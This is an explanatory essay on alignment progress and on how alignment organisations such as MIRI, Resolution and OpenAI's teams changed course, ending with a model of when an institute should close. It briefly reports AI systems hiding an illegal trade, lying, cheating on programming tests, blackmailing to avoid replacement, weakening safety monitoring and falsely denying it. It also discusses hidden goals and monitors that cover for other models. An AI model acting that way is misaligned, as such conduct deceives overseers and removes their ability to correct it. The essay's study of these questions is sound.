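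Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), supports this with several experiments. In one, a model playing a stock trader under pressure made an illegal trade on inside information and then hid it. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model had guessed that its bosses wanted this. Firm instructions for or against such behaviour moved the rate to nearly 100 percent or nearly zero. In another, researchers trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity, and its rate of lying fell from 25 to 5 percent.

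These results show that developers can steer current models, but it is somewhat worrying that a model will cover up a crime to please its boss. Garriga-Alonso's best evidence may be the reasoning that models write out before they answer. He argues that models are not yet capable enough to hide a plot in that reasoning, and that nobody has seen them planning to take over.

He also warns that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger. Because he left, he is one of the doubters a survey of the remaining researchers would miss.

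In a debate with Garriga-Alonso, Simon Lermen countered that people may get only one chance to solve alignment, and that present methods are too weak to work on much more capable systems. Garriga-Alonso replied that progress is gradual and new models are expensive to build, so no single model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. He concluded that developers can fail many times and learn from their failures, as engineers do when a bridge falls.

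Leike wrote optimistically about alignment in 2022, but his confidence later wavered. In early 2025 he was nervous enough about deceptive models to write an internal memo about them at Anthropic. OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests. Over the rest of the year, fairly simple changes to training made the models behave much better. In Anthropic's tests, the rate of "agentic misalignment", such as blackmailing people to avoid being replaced, fell to essentially zero and stayed there.

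Leike still calls the hard part of alignment unsolved. People can read and understand what current models do, but once they can't, developers will be trying to improve a score they don't fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, whose answers are difficult to judge, and made little progress. He plans to build an AI researcher about as good as a human one, check its work while people can still follow it, and let it find out how to align a smarter AI.

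A commenter on Leike's essay pointed out a weakness in this plan. Human scientists catch each other's errors partly because different groups make different mistakes, but if thousands of copies of one model do the research and check each other's work, they may all miss the same error. WHO, by comparison, chose its experts from as many countries as it could.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak is less confident in automated researchers. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he argues that alignment is improving, but too slowly for the rising stakes. He thinks researchers need many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea, and that people will meanwhile keep giving AI systems more dangerous work. He considers it important good news that models have not been conspiring with each other, because this means developers can use some models to monitor others.

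Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, agrees that current models are mostly well aligned. He thinks the crucial test will be overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody has faced yet. He is especially worried that a misaligned model helping to design its successor could pass on its own goals instead of its developers', and that nothing would visibly go wrong until a later, more capable generation. This is a serious problem for Garriga-Alonso's comparison with bridges, because engineers can learn from a collapse only if they notice it.

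The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most pessimistic. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with methods like today's would be lethal. In their view, because training rewards a model for what it does, the model can learn to do the right things for reasons very different from those its makers intended. This matters little in practice while the model is weak, but could kill people once it no longer needs them to achieve its goals. MIRI has largely turned from research to campaigning for a halt to work on superintelligence.

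Hubinger and Yudkowsky once compared their views of what Claude 3 Opus would want if it could learn and reflect much further. Hubinger thought that choosing between its values and those of an average person would be a close call, and that he would probably pick Claude. Yudkowsky put the model "not more than one millionth" of the way there. They had no test to settle the disagreement, as doctors might when they disagree about a rash.

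### Evidence from late 2026

Most of these statements date from late 2025 or early 2026, and models have become much more capable since. The newer evidence mainly concerns whether good behaviour in training carries over to situations the training did not cover.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing temptation. This finding supports Garriga-Alonso. Training directly on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, which shows how easily a developer could raise a score without making the model any safer.

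In December 2026, Jack Lindsey gave a more pessimistic account in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, since some kinds of training can carry over to new situations while many others do not. But a developer would have to know beforehand which kind it was using.

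Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents of its agents misbehaving. Later that month, according to ABC News, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, including one that then falsely denied doing so. The company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

None of this proves that an AI system was plotting, but a false denial about disabled monitoring is closer to the behaviour that worried Lermen and Hubinger than anything Garriga-Alonso described a year earlier. The number of incidents is hard to interpret because outsiders do not know how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. OpenAI also decides which cases to publish, whereas WHO offered a reward to the first person who could prove it wrong.

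### What would change their minds

Garriga-Alonso has said that his view depends on each generation of models helping people to align the next without its values drifting. Clear evidence of drift would count heavily against that view. So would a model that pursued a hidden plan while writing innocent-looking reasoning, since he relies on models' written reasoning as a check. Dalrymple and Barak both place some hope in using models to monitor other models, and would have to reconsider if the monitors began hiding the misbehavior of the models they monitored.

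Leike and Hubinger need evidence from work that people cannot follow at the time but can check afterwards. Suppose a model writes thousands of programs that are too complicated for its reviewers, and has many chances to cheat without anyone noticing. If slower, more expensive checks later found almost no cheating, even in models much better than people at the task, both men would have less reason to worry.

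Researchers could also borrow Francis's design. One team would secretly train some models to pursue a hidden goal and leave others alone. A second team would examine all of them and try to identify the ones with the hidden goal, while a third party kept the list of which models those were. Researchers have already run small versions of this with deliberately misaligned models, which they call model organisms. Success would show that auditors can find the kinds of misalignment that people know how to plant, though a goal that arose by accident might be harder to spot.

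Good behaviour alone will do little to persuade MIRI that alignment is solved, because its theory predicts good behaviour until a system is strong enough to stop cooperating. The theory could still be right, but testing it requires other evidence. Researchers might learn to identify a model's aims from its internal workings and use them to predict what it would do in situations it had never met. If those predictions kept proving right as models became more capable, MIRI would find it much harder to argue that nobody knows what aims these systems have. If the predictions failed, the optimists would have a good reason to change their minds while people could still stop development.

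## What alignment organizations have done when their problem changed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has worked on alignment longer than any other organization. It has changed its main work about six times since 2000 but has never said that the problem was solved. In 2023 its leaders concluded that alignment research would probably come too late, and they began campaigning for a halt to AI development. Other alignment groups have responded differently to much the same facts, and for some of them a company, a government or a funder made the decision.

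### From speeding up AI to aligning it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in an update (MIRI, 2024) that the founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence meant greater morality. A scholarly history, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, instead describes the original mission as building safe advanced AI and the institute as aware of the risks. Both accounts could be true if the founders expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to be safe anyway. MIRI's account reflects worse on its own founders, which is some reason to believe it.

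When Yudkowsky looked into how to make such a machine friendly to people, he decided that he had been completely wrong about intelligence and morality. By about 2003 the institute was working on what people now call alignment.

From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly tried to interest other people in the problem. Yudkowsky wrote essays on reasoning and AI that led to the web forum LessWrong, and the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to a mathematical research programme called Agent Foundations. Standard theories treat an agent as separate from its environment, which it observes and acts on through a fixed channel. But a real AI system runs on a computer inside the world it is reasoning about, and MIRI's researchers wanted theories that could describe such a system.

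By 2017 MIRI's leaders had seen how much money was going into AI and worried that smarter-than-human systems might arrive fairly soon. They started a second programme that involved more engineering. MIRI hoped to find a practical alternative to training networks the way most developers did, so that people could more easily understand an AI's reasoning. It kept most of this work secret.

### The research that "largely failed"

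MIRI gave up on the new programme in December 2020. Its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the task was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Other researchers could not work out the reason either, because they had not seen most of the research.

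Speed was part of the trouble, because Soares thought the field was working to a deadline and even a sound project could fail by taking too long.

Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the research or started new experiments. MIRI listed three possible plans, all involving more alignment research, and closing was not among them. In that respect it resembled the polio foundation in the 1950s. But unlike an organization intent on its own survival, it put off its winter fundraiser until it had firmer plans to show donors, and its annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. Having money in the bank made this easier. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had given it $4.38 million in 2020 alone.

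### Turning to policy

In 2023 MIRI's leaders became even less hopeful about research and slightly more hopeful about politics. GPT-4 and the model behind ChatGPT were more impressive than some of the staff had expected, which suggested that less time was left. Politicians and the public also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky wrote an article for *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Bourgon attended a Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

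MIRI made policy its main objective, used public communication to support it, and gave research a lower priority. It wanted governments to agree to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI, or at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop it later. Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to work.

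Only three of the turns in MIRI's history fit the categories of a solved, moot or redefined problem or a failed approach.

| Turn | Closest label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| About 2003, from speeding up AI to aligning it | Redefined | The founders still wanted AI to go well, but Yudkowsky now thought it would be dangerous by default |
| About 2006, to building a community | None | The problem was the same, and MIRI wanted more people to work on it |
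| 2013, to Agent Foundations | None | The problem was the same, and MIRI went back to working on it directly |
| 2017, to a new way of building AI | None | MIRI's leaders expected powerful AI sooner and wanted a more practical route |
| 2020, away from the 2017 research | Failed approach | The research had not worked and the problem remained |
| 2023, to policy and public warning | Moot, by forecast | MIRI expected research to finish too late to change the outcome |

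The label for 2023 needs the qualification because MIRI was predicting that its research would not matter, whereas the Townsend clubs' plan became moot because the Depression had ended. MIRI's prediction depended on when superintelligence would arrive and how long alignment research would take. In a poll that autumn, which most of MIRI's researchers answered, the median forecast for human-level AI was nine years away.

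It was harder to guess how long the research would take. A reader of Bourgon's update argued that conceptual progress is often invisible until it suddenly arrives, as with Einstein's theory of relativity. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence about whether somebody else could succeed. This is a good argument for funding new people, but a weaker one for keeping MIRI's leaders on research, since they had tried for most of two decades and no longer believed in their own ideas.

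Such a forecast might also no longer hold if governments halted AI development. Alignment researchers would then have time again, and MIRI's old work would matter more than it did in 2023.

### Thiergart's dissent

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the change, and Bourgon included the disagreement in a footnote. Thiergart accepted that MIRI could help with policy and communications in the short term but thought research remained its greater strength. Thiergart wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and work on technical questions that regulators needed to answer, such as how to measure whether an AI system meets a safety standard. The research would be for government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies, who might respond better to technical evidence than to the philosophical arguments MIRI was offering the public.

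MIRI followed part of this advice by setting up a Technical Governance Team. The team has studied how inspectors could check whether a country was keeping to an agreement on AI, with methods such as tracking the location of specialized chips. It has also commented on American standards and helped draft the European Union's code of practice. But MIRI put most of its effort into reaching the public, which Thiergart had advised against.

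Bourgon defended frequent changes of this kind with the motto "keep your identity small". He thought MIRI should be only a group of people who care about how AI turns out and share a loose set of intuitions. If one of its well-known beliefs or strategies proved wrong, MIRI should drop it. This attitude probably helped Soares write publicly that his own project had failed, which few directors do.

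MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* gives the organization's purpose as ensuring that smarter-than-human AI systems have "a positive impact". That purpose is broad enough to justify both building superintelligence quickly in 2000 and campaigning against building it in 2023, so MIRI's leaders can't use it to decide when to close the organization.

### Letting the researchers go

In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave and its members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team, but they had come to doubt that such work could produce significant results in time. MIRI considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding, but its leaders decided that parting made the most sense.

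No other organization was ready to take the team on. In August 2024, one of its members, Abram Demski, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet found money to continue. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that ended his job. By comparison, the Rockefeller hookworm commission had a successor in place eighteen months before it closed.

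A reader of the announcement asked why an organization campaigning for a pause would give up research that people could use during the pause. MIRI's Rob Bensinger had earlier proposed an international alliance to halt AI, but a halt alone would not solve alignment. Someone on MIRI's side replied that its leaders were glad Agent Foundations existed but did not have enough hope in it to support it themselves. MIRI still funded some other alignment research.

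Soares and Yudkowsky had another reason. They thought that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment at all, and that humanity should first make people smarter and let them solve it. The reader pointed out that even much smarter people would want all the earlier work they could get. That seems right, and keeping a small theory team would have cost little compared with MIRI's reserves of about $16 million. Another reader came to think the team would do better in an organization that believed in its work. This is the best argument for the split, though it would have been stronger if MIRI had found that organization first.

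The new strategy also required different people. One reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy wondered whether staff hired for their technical skill and optimism about solving alignment could move to policy and outreach. MIRI mostly hired new people for this work. According to MIRI (2026), its communications team had grown from five people to thirteen by March 2026.

### Whether the donors followed

MIRI (2024) admitted that it did not know whether the people who had paid for its research would pay for a campaign, but suggested that the new message might be easier to fund because it was simpler. The worry was reasonable, since donations to the polio foundation had fallen by nearly half within four years of their peak.

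In December 2025, MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years and raised $3.4 million, or 57 percent of its $6 million target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) shows that this total includes matching money. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, which was only 41 percent of the $4.4 million that MIRI had wanted from them directly, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million to match the first part of that.

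Missing the target is weak evidence that donors do not follow a change of mission, because MIRI based the target on what it needed, not on what donors had given in the past. It expected to end the year with $10 million and wanted $16 million, enough for two years at its planned budget, so it asked for the $6 million difference (MIRI, 2025). The $3.4 million it raised was the most any MIRI fundraiser had brought in, including those it ran as a research institute. Cryptocurrency prices had also fallen in late 2025, and many of MIRI's earlier donors had made their money in cryptocurrency.

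Then, in January 2026, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to cover the rest of the target, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. His foundation, Good Ventures, provided most of the money behind Open Philanthropy, which had supported MIRI's failed research. So at least one very large donor supported MIRI both before and after the change.

Returning donors made up 155 of the 350 in the fundraiser and gave 62 percent of the money. We can't tell whether 155 is a large share of the 2019 donors without knowing how many there were. The share may not matter much to MIRI, since Moskovitz's gift was more than five times what all 350 donors gave. The March of Dimes had no donor like that and needed millions of families to care about birth defects.

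### MIRI in late 2026

MIRI now describes its earlier efforts as having "failed to prevent the current emergency", and calls for AI development to stop until somebody has solved alignment. In 2026 it mostly campaigns, though its Technical Governance Team also had six papers accepted that summer for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. In June, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will also read its warnings. That may work, but a group that had drifted from its mission would also start covering more popular subjects, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

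The goal is fairly specific, since anyone could see whether the major governments had signed an agreement to halt, and MIRI has published a draft of one. That makes it a better goal than O'Connor's "flexible force".

In its autumn updates, MIRI wrote that the "global conversation on AI has begun". It cited calls by AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents involving rogue AI. MIRI's bet that people would listen looks better than it did in 2023. It is unclear how much MIRI contributed to this change, because the incidents would have alarmed people anyway. There is no international agreement to halt AI development.

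MIRI could also lose credibility if alignment goes well. Soon after MIRI turned to policy, one reader worried that a few years of apparent progress, real or not, would destroy the credibility of an organization known for saying that alignment was very hard. Another answered that MIRI should say what it believed, and that if it proved wrong, people ought to trust it less on other subjects too. The behaviour of current models has since improved enough to make this question relevant now.

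### Resolution

The founders of Resolution, a nonprofit started in 2026, share some of MIRI's pessimism. They doubt that alignment will be ready before superintelligence, or that the AI companies' experiments will give good reason for confidence beforehand. But they concluded that the field needed more theoretical research, done much faster.

Resolution, first called Sequent, brought together researchers from the alignment team of Britain's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how structure forms inside a network during training. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, now leads Resolution. The founders wanted 40 to 80 staff within two years and $100–150 million to begin with, whereas MIRI has never spent more than about $8 million in a year. They were preparing to raise at least ten times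 their initial target if the early work went well.

The founders gave several reasons for merging instead of cooperating from a distance. One was that the two groups' ideas complement each other. Timaeus's theory might show when in training a developer can best influence a model, but not what the model should learn. Irving's team worked on scalable oversight (using AI systems to help people judge work they could not judge alone), which could fill that gap. The founders also expected to have only two or three years, and separate groups that exchange ideas every six months would have only four to six exchanges in that time.

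Money and security mattered too. The founders expected AI to do much of the research, which requires a lot of computing, and they thought one large organization could raise the money to pay for it more easily than several small ones. AI companies may also refuse to share their most advanced models with outsiders who cannot protect them from theft, and good protection costs too much for a group of ten people.

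The founders could have got models, computers and security by joining an AI company. They stayed out partly because they "might need to yell" if their research found only obstacles, and they wanted to be free to do so. They also thought that safety research inside the companies had narrowed to a few kinds of experiment, and that anyone who joined would be drawn into urgent work on current products.

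A merger can also narrow research. Resolution plans to give its research directors considerable freedom, but all of them will report to Irving. It admits that it may draw experienced researchers away from smaller groups, and it has no current plans to train beginners. That is a real drawback in a field already short of people who can lead a team.

Whether Resolution or MIRI is right depends largely on whether AI can speed up theoretical work. Resolution's founders are not sure it can do so in time. AI systems still make mistakes, and some mistakes in choosing what to study are very hard to catch. But the founders expect theory to benefit more than most fields, because researchers can use proofs to reject bad work in a way they can't with experiments alone.

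Agent foundations is on Resolution's list of promising subjects. One of MIRI's readers at first opposed the 2024 split because they thought AI might soon make such theory much faster. In 2020, MIRI had considered becoming a home for many approaches to alignment, which is close to what Resolution is trying to be. If Resolution succeeds, MIRI will have left theoretical research about two years too early.

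### A change of name in Britain

Irving's former employer had already been through a change its researchers did not choose. The British government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That June the American government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

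The institute got a new name, but its alignment work continued, and its alignment team went on to run the Alignment Project, a £30 million research fund. The government had slightly redefined the institute's problem, dropping social harms and adding crime, but alignment also fit under "security".

The institute lost its chief scientist and much of that team the following year. None of the reasons they gave for founding Resolution concerned the institute's new name. Still, the government dropped one subject by press release and could drop another the same way, and an alignment team inside a government institute has no board of its own to object.

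### OpenAI's two teams

OpenAI's Superalignment team had a fixed term that looked good on paper. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike would lead it. They planned to build the kind of automated researcher that Leike still hopes for, and to test it partly by deliberately making some models misaligned and checking whether their methods could catch them.

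In a footnote, the company said that solving the problem would include giving evidence that convinced the machine-learning and safety community it was solved. By this standard, the company would not be the only judge of its own work, which is more than most alignment groups have promised.

The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who agreed that it never got close to that amount. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. One of the people cited said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant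 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or very little until the last year.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and one disagreed with the others about when the shortage began. But Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The team's problem was still unsolved and still mattered when OpenAI disbanded it, but the company's leaders had partly redefined that problem. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman told Leike in a reply that they would emphasize testing models under development over theories about how to make future ones safe. The hookworm commission could rely on its five years because Rockefeller had pledged a definite sum. A four-year term like the OpenAI team's gives little security if the funders can change their minds in the first year.

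Leike took much the same plan to Anthropic, so the work did not disappear. Closing a team inside a company may lose less of the work than closing a nonprofit, as long as a competitor wants to hire the team's members.

OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. Despite its name, the team was not a group of researchers trying to align superintelligence. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company broke it up in early 2026 and moved its seven members to other teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that by August both Achiam and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had left.

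### Groups that closed

No alignment organization appears to have closed because it succeeded, so there is no direct evidence of how staff and donors would behave if they thought their organization's problem was solved. The groups that closed in 2025 and 2026 mostly did so because they ran out of money or their managers lost interest. Most of what outsiders know about these groups comes from the people who ran them.

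Arkose, a small nonprofit that tried to bring experienced machine-learning researchers into AI safety, closed in 2025 because it could not find funding. It had held calls with 311 researchers in a year and a half. It reported that 78 percent said the first call had sped up their involvement, but only 52 percent had answered the question, so about 40 percent of everyone it spoke to reported this. That is still quite good if the answers were honest. Funders gave Arkose little or no explanation. Its staff chose to close instead of remaking the programme to suit funders, which is the opposite of goal displacement.

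The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the American government about catastrophic risks, also closed in 2025. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* attributes the closure to the Center's hiring mistakes and to funders who preferred research to advocacy. Within about a year, MIRI had raised more than $16 million for advocacy and related research. MIRI's long history and bestselling book seem likely to have mattered more than the kind of work it proposed, though funders' preferences may have changed in the meantime.

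The Long-Term Future Fund is the most useful example for a board considering closure, although it made grants and did no research. It started in 2017, when few others funded AI safety work. In 2026 its managers chose to close it, even though money was plentiful. One of them explains in *Closing the LTFF* that several other funders now make similar grants, that the managers had more valuable things to do, and that some of their favourite grants had created legal risks for the charity that housed the fund.

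They thought donors had trusted them personally to choose the grants, so they kept control of up to three-quarters of what was left. Most of it will go out through Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking scheme that another of the fund's managers, Oliver Habryka, had started. This was an obvious conflict of interest, and Lightcone agreed to waive its 5 percent fee. The rest will go to a new body, the Transformative AI Fund, so it can make grants before it raises its own money.

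The managers decided against giving the new fund their old name as well, because the name's reputation came from their own judgement and the new team had not yet earned it.

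## What an alignment institute should do if its problem is solved, moot or redefined

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund could see that other funders were making similar grants, which made closing easier to justify. The board of an alignment institute will rarely have such clear evidence. The institute's researchers will disagree about the state of the problem, and the board will have to act before they agree.

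A hypothetical institute has 40 staff and an $80 million endowment. Its founders wanted to stop advanced AI systems from pursuing goals that nobody intended.

### If alignment looks solved

The argument for closing the institute is that donors paid for a result, somebody has achieved it, and 40 people who understand AI could be working on something else. But the board will only ever think that alignment is probably solved.

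It can make two mistakes. If it closes and the problem turns out to be unsolved, the world loses whatever the institute would have contributed. Call that loss L. If it continues and the problem really is solved, it wastes money and talent that could have gone elsewhere. Call that loss S. With p as the probability that the problem is solved, closing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L and continuing has an expected loss of p × S. Closing is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which works out as

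p > L / (L + S)

Suppose the board thinks that closing wrongly would be 20 times as bad as continuing needlessly, so L is 20 and S is 1. The threshold is then 20/21, or about 95 percent. A board that is 90 percent sure should carry on, because the expected loss is 2 from closing and 0.9 from continuing.

L is the hardest term to estimate. It should count only the difference that this one institute would make, given what everybody else would still be doing. People who fear that misaligned AI could kill everyone will be tempted to count the whole future of humanity instead. If that made L a million times S, the threshold would be 99.9999 percent and no alignment institute would ever close. A review of AI safety by Dickens for the research organization Rethink Priorities identified 77 organizations. If all their remaining work together were worth 1,000 times S, an average member's share would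 be about 13 times S, and its threshold would be 93 percent. If other groups would hire its best people and continue half of their projects, L would fall to about 6.5 times S and the threshold to 87 percent.

Insiders tend to overrate their own unfinished work, so they will probably set L too high. If the staff say 20 and a fair outsider would say 4, the staff will wait for 95 percent confidence when 80 percent would be enough. The board could ask researchers elsewhere which of the institute's results they would have missed, and how long someone else would have taken to get them.

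The board could also keep a smaller staff instead of closing or carrying on in full. Suppose a fifth of the staff could preserve three-quarters of L by watching for signs that the solution was failing. The table gives the expected losses, with the best choice in each row in bold.

| Probability that alignment is solved | Continue in full | Keep a small team | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | **0.80** | 1.16 | 4.00 |
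| 90% | 0.90 | **0.68** | 2.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | **0.44** | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.25 | **0.20** |

On these numbers, the small team is the best choice when the board is about 86 to 99 percent sure. The proportions are invented, and a small team might do much worse than assumed here, but a board that is fairly sure but not certain should probably still, in most cases, shrink the institute before closing it.

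None of this makes p easier to estimate. Nobody has a test that could certify a solution, so the board would have to rely on the opinions of informed outsiders, few of whom would put p close to 87 percent in late 2026.

The case for taking on a new problem looks strongest after a success, when the institute has a good reputation and researchers with widely useful skills. The risk that a dictator could misuse a perfectly aligned AI system would also be hard to ignore. But preventing such misuse is mostly a matter of law and politics, and machine-learning researchers have no special talent for either. They would have to show that they could do this work better than the people already doing it.

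### When AI systems do the research

In 2019 Buck Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI and later co-founded Redwood Research, described what would persuade him that more work on AI safety was not worth much. One of his conditions was a clear plan for aligning even superintelligent AI, which developers could adopt without further work to make it cheaper or easier. He found it hard to imagine checking such a plan himself, just as he could not imagine being convinced that an operating system was secure. But he would stop working on AI safety if Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei all thought alignment was solved.

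His other conditions describe ways the work could become moot. AI might be so far off that something else would transform the world first. The world might do enough alignment research without him, perhaps because companies needed it to improve their products. Or people might lose their comparative advantage at the work because AI systems did it better. He thought this last change would be pretty obvious if it happened.

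*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well AI models and 24 human experts chose experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each person or model decided what to try and what to conclude, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Everyone had up to 40 hours on a single graphics processor.

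Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The trend is clearer, with the leading models' efficiency doubling about every three months since December 2025, although the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

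The tasks suited the models because each could be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. They did not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions, which makes the result less comforting.

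Two experiments from Anthropic's fellows programme tested AI systems on alignment work. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude worked on how a weak model can train a stronger one, which is a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. In a week, two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. The copies closed 97 percent in five more days, for about $18,000. But their best method gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

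Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models. On all seven kinds for which 28 experienced researchers also offered ideas, the agents' best method beat the researchers' best idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The comparison of methods favours the agents, because each researcher submitted an idea without being able to test and improve it, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A research director should be more worried that agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

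All this evidence comes from problems with a measurable answer. Carlsmith explains that other kinds of research are harder to check. When research only has to improve a number, anyone can see whether it has. Most experimental work on alignment resembles ordinary science, where people must interpret results but can test their interpretations with further experiments. But people can check some conceptual work, such as an argument about what a safe plan would have to include, only by thinking about it and arguing. They have a poor record of settling questions that way, as philosophy and politics show, so it is harder to know whether a machine is doing this work well.

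In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, the alignment researcher David Africa (2026) expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months, and advised funders to stop paying people to do it. He thought it would take longer than 18 months to automate turning a vague worry into a precise question, such as defining "deceptive alignment" well enough that a test for it would measure the right thing. He admitted that the evidence for this second forecast was thin.

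If they are right, an institute will become moot one project at a time. Where somebody could easily check a project's results, the board should assume that AI will soon do the work, and stop hiring for it. If AI systems run by other people would supply 90 percent of what the institute would have contributed, L drops from 20 to 2 and the threshold for closing drops from 95 to 67 percent. The board could then be right to close the institute despite a one-in-three chance that alignment was still unsolved, because the institute would be adding so little.

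### A cancelled research team

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has already stopped a project for this reason. Its Safeguarded AI programme was meant to produce AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, and ARIA had planned to award £18 million to a nonprofit that would develop the machine learning for it. ARIA cancelled the competition for that award in November 2025, shortly before applications were due to close.

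ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) is an interview with David Dalrymple, who directed the programme. Over the previous year, every leading model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities the new team was supposed to develop. He told two colleagues that he would probably choose no team, but he had not thought of cancelling the whole effort. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

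The programme focused on tools that check software and hardware mathematically. These tools should become more useful as AI gets better at writing proofs. ARIA also narrowed the programme's first applications to cybersecurity, and Dalrymple later moved to an advisory role.

Cancelling a team that did not exist yet was much easier than closing one with staff and a lease would be. The cancellation mostly hurt the people who had spent weeks on their applications. Still, an able director had concluded that the work was losing its value but did not see that he could stop it until a colleague suggested it. An institute's board should make someone responsible for suggesting when to stop.

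### Who would check the machines

The best reason to carry on is that somebody has to judge the research that AI systems produce. Carlsmith distinguishes two milestones. At the first, AI systems can safely do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, though people may still need to supervise and check it. At the second, which he calls "hand-off", people no longer play any meaningful part in making sure that the research is safe or good. An institute that produces research could become unnecessary at the first milestone, but one that evaluates research would have work until the second.

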